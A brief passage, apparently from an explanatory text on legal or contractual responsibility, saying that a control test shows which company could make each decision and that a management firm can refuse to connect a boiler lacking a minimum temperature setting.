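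The control test also helps identify which company could have carried out each decision. If the companies that could add a minimum temperature will not do so, the management firm can still refuse to connect the boiler.
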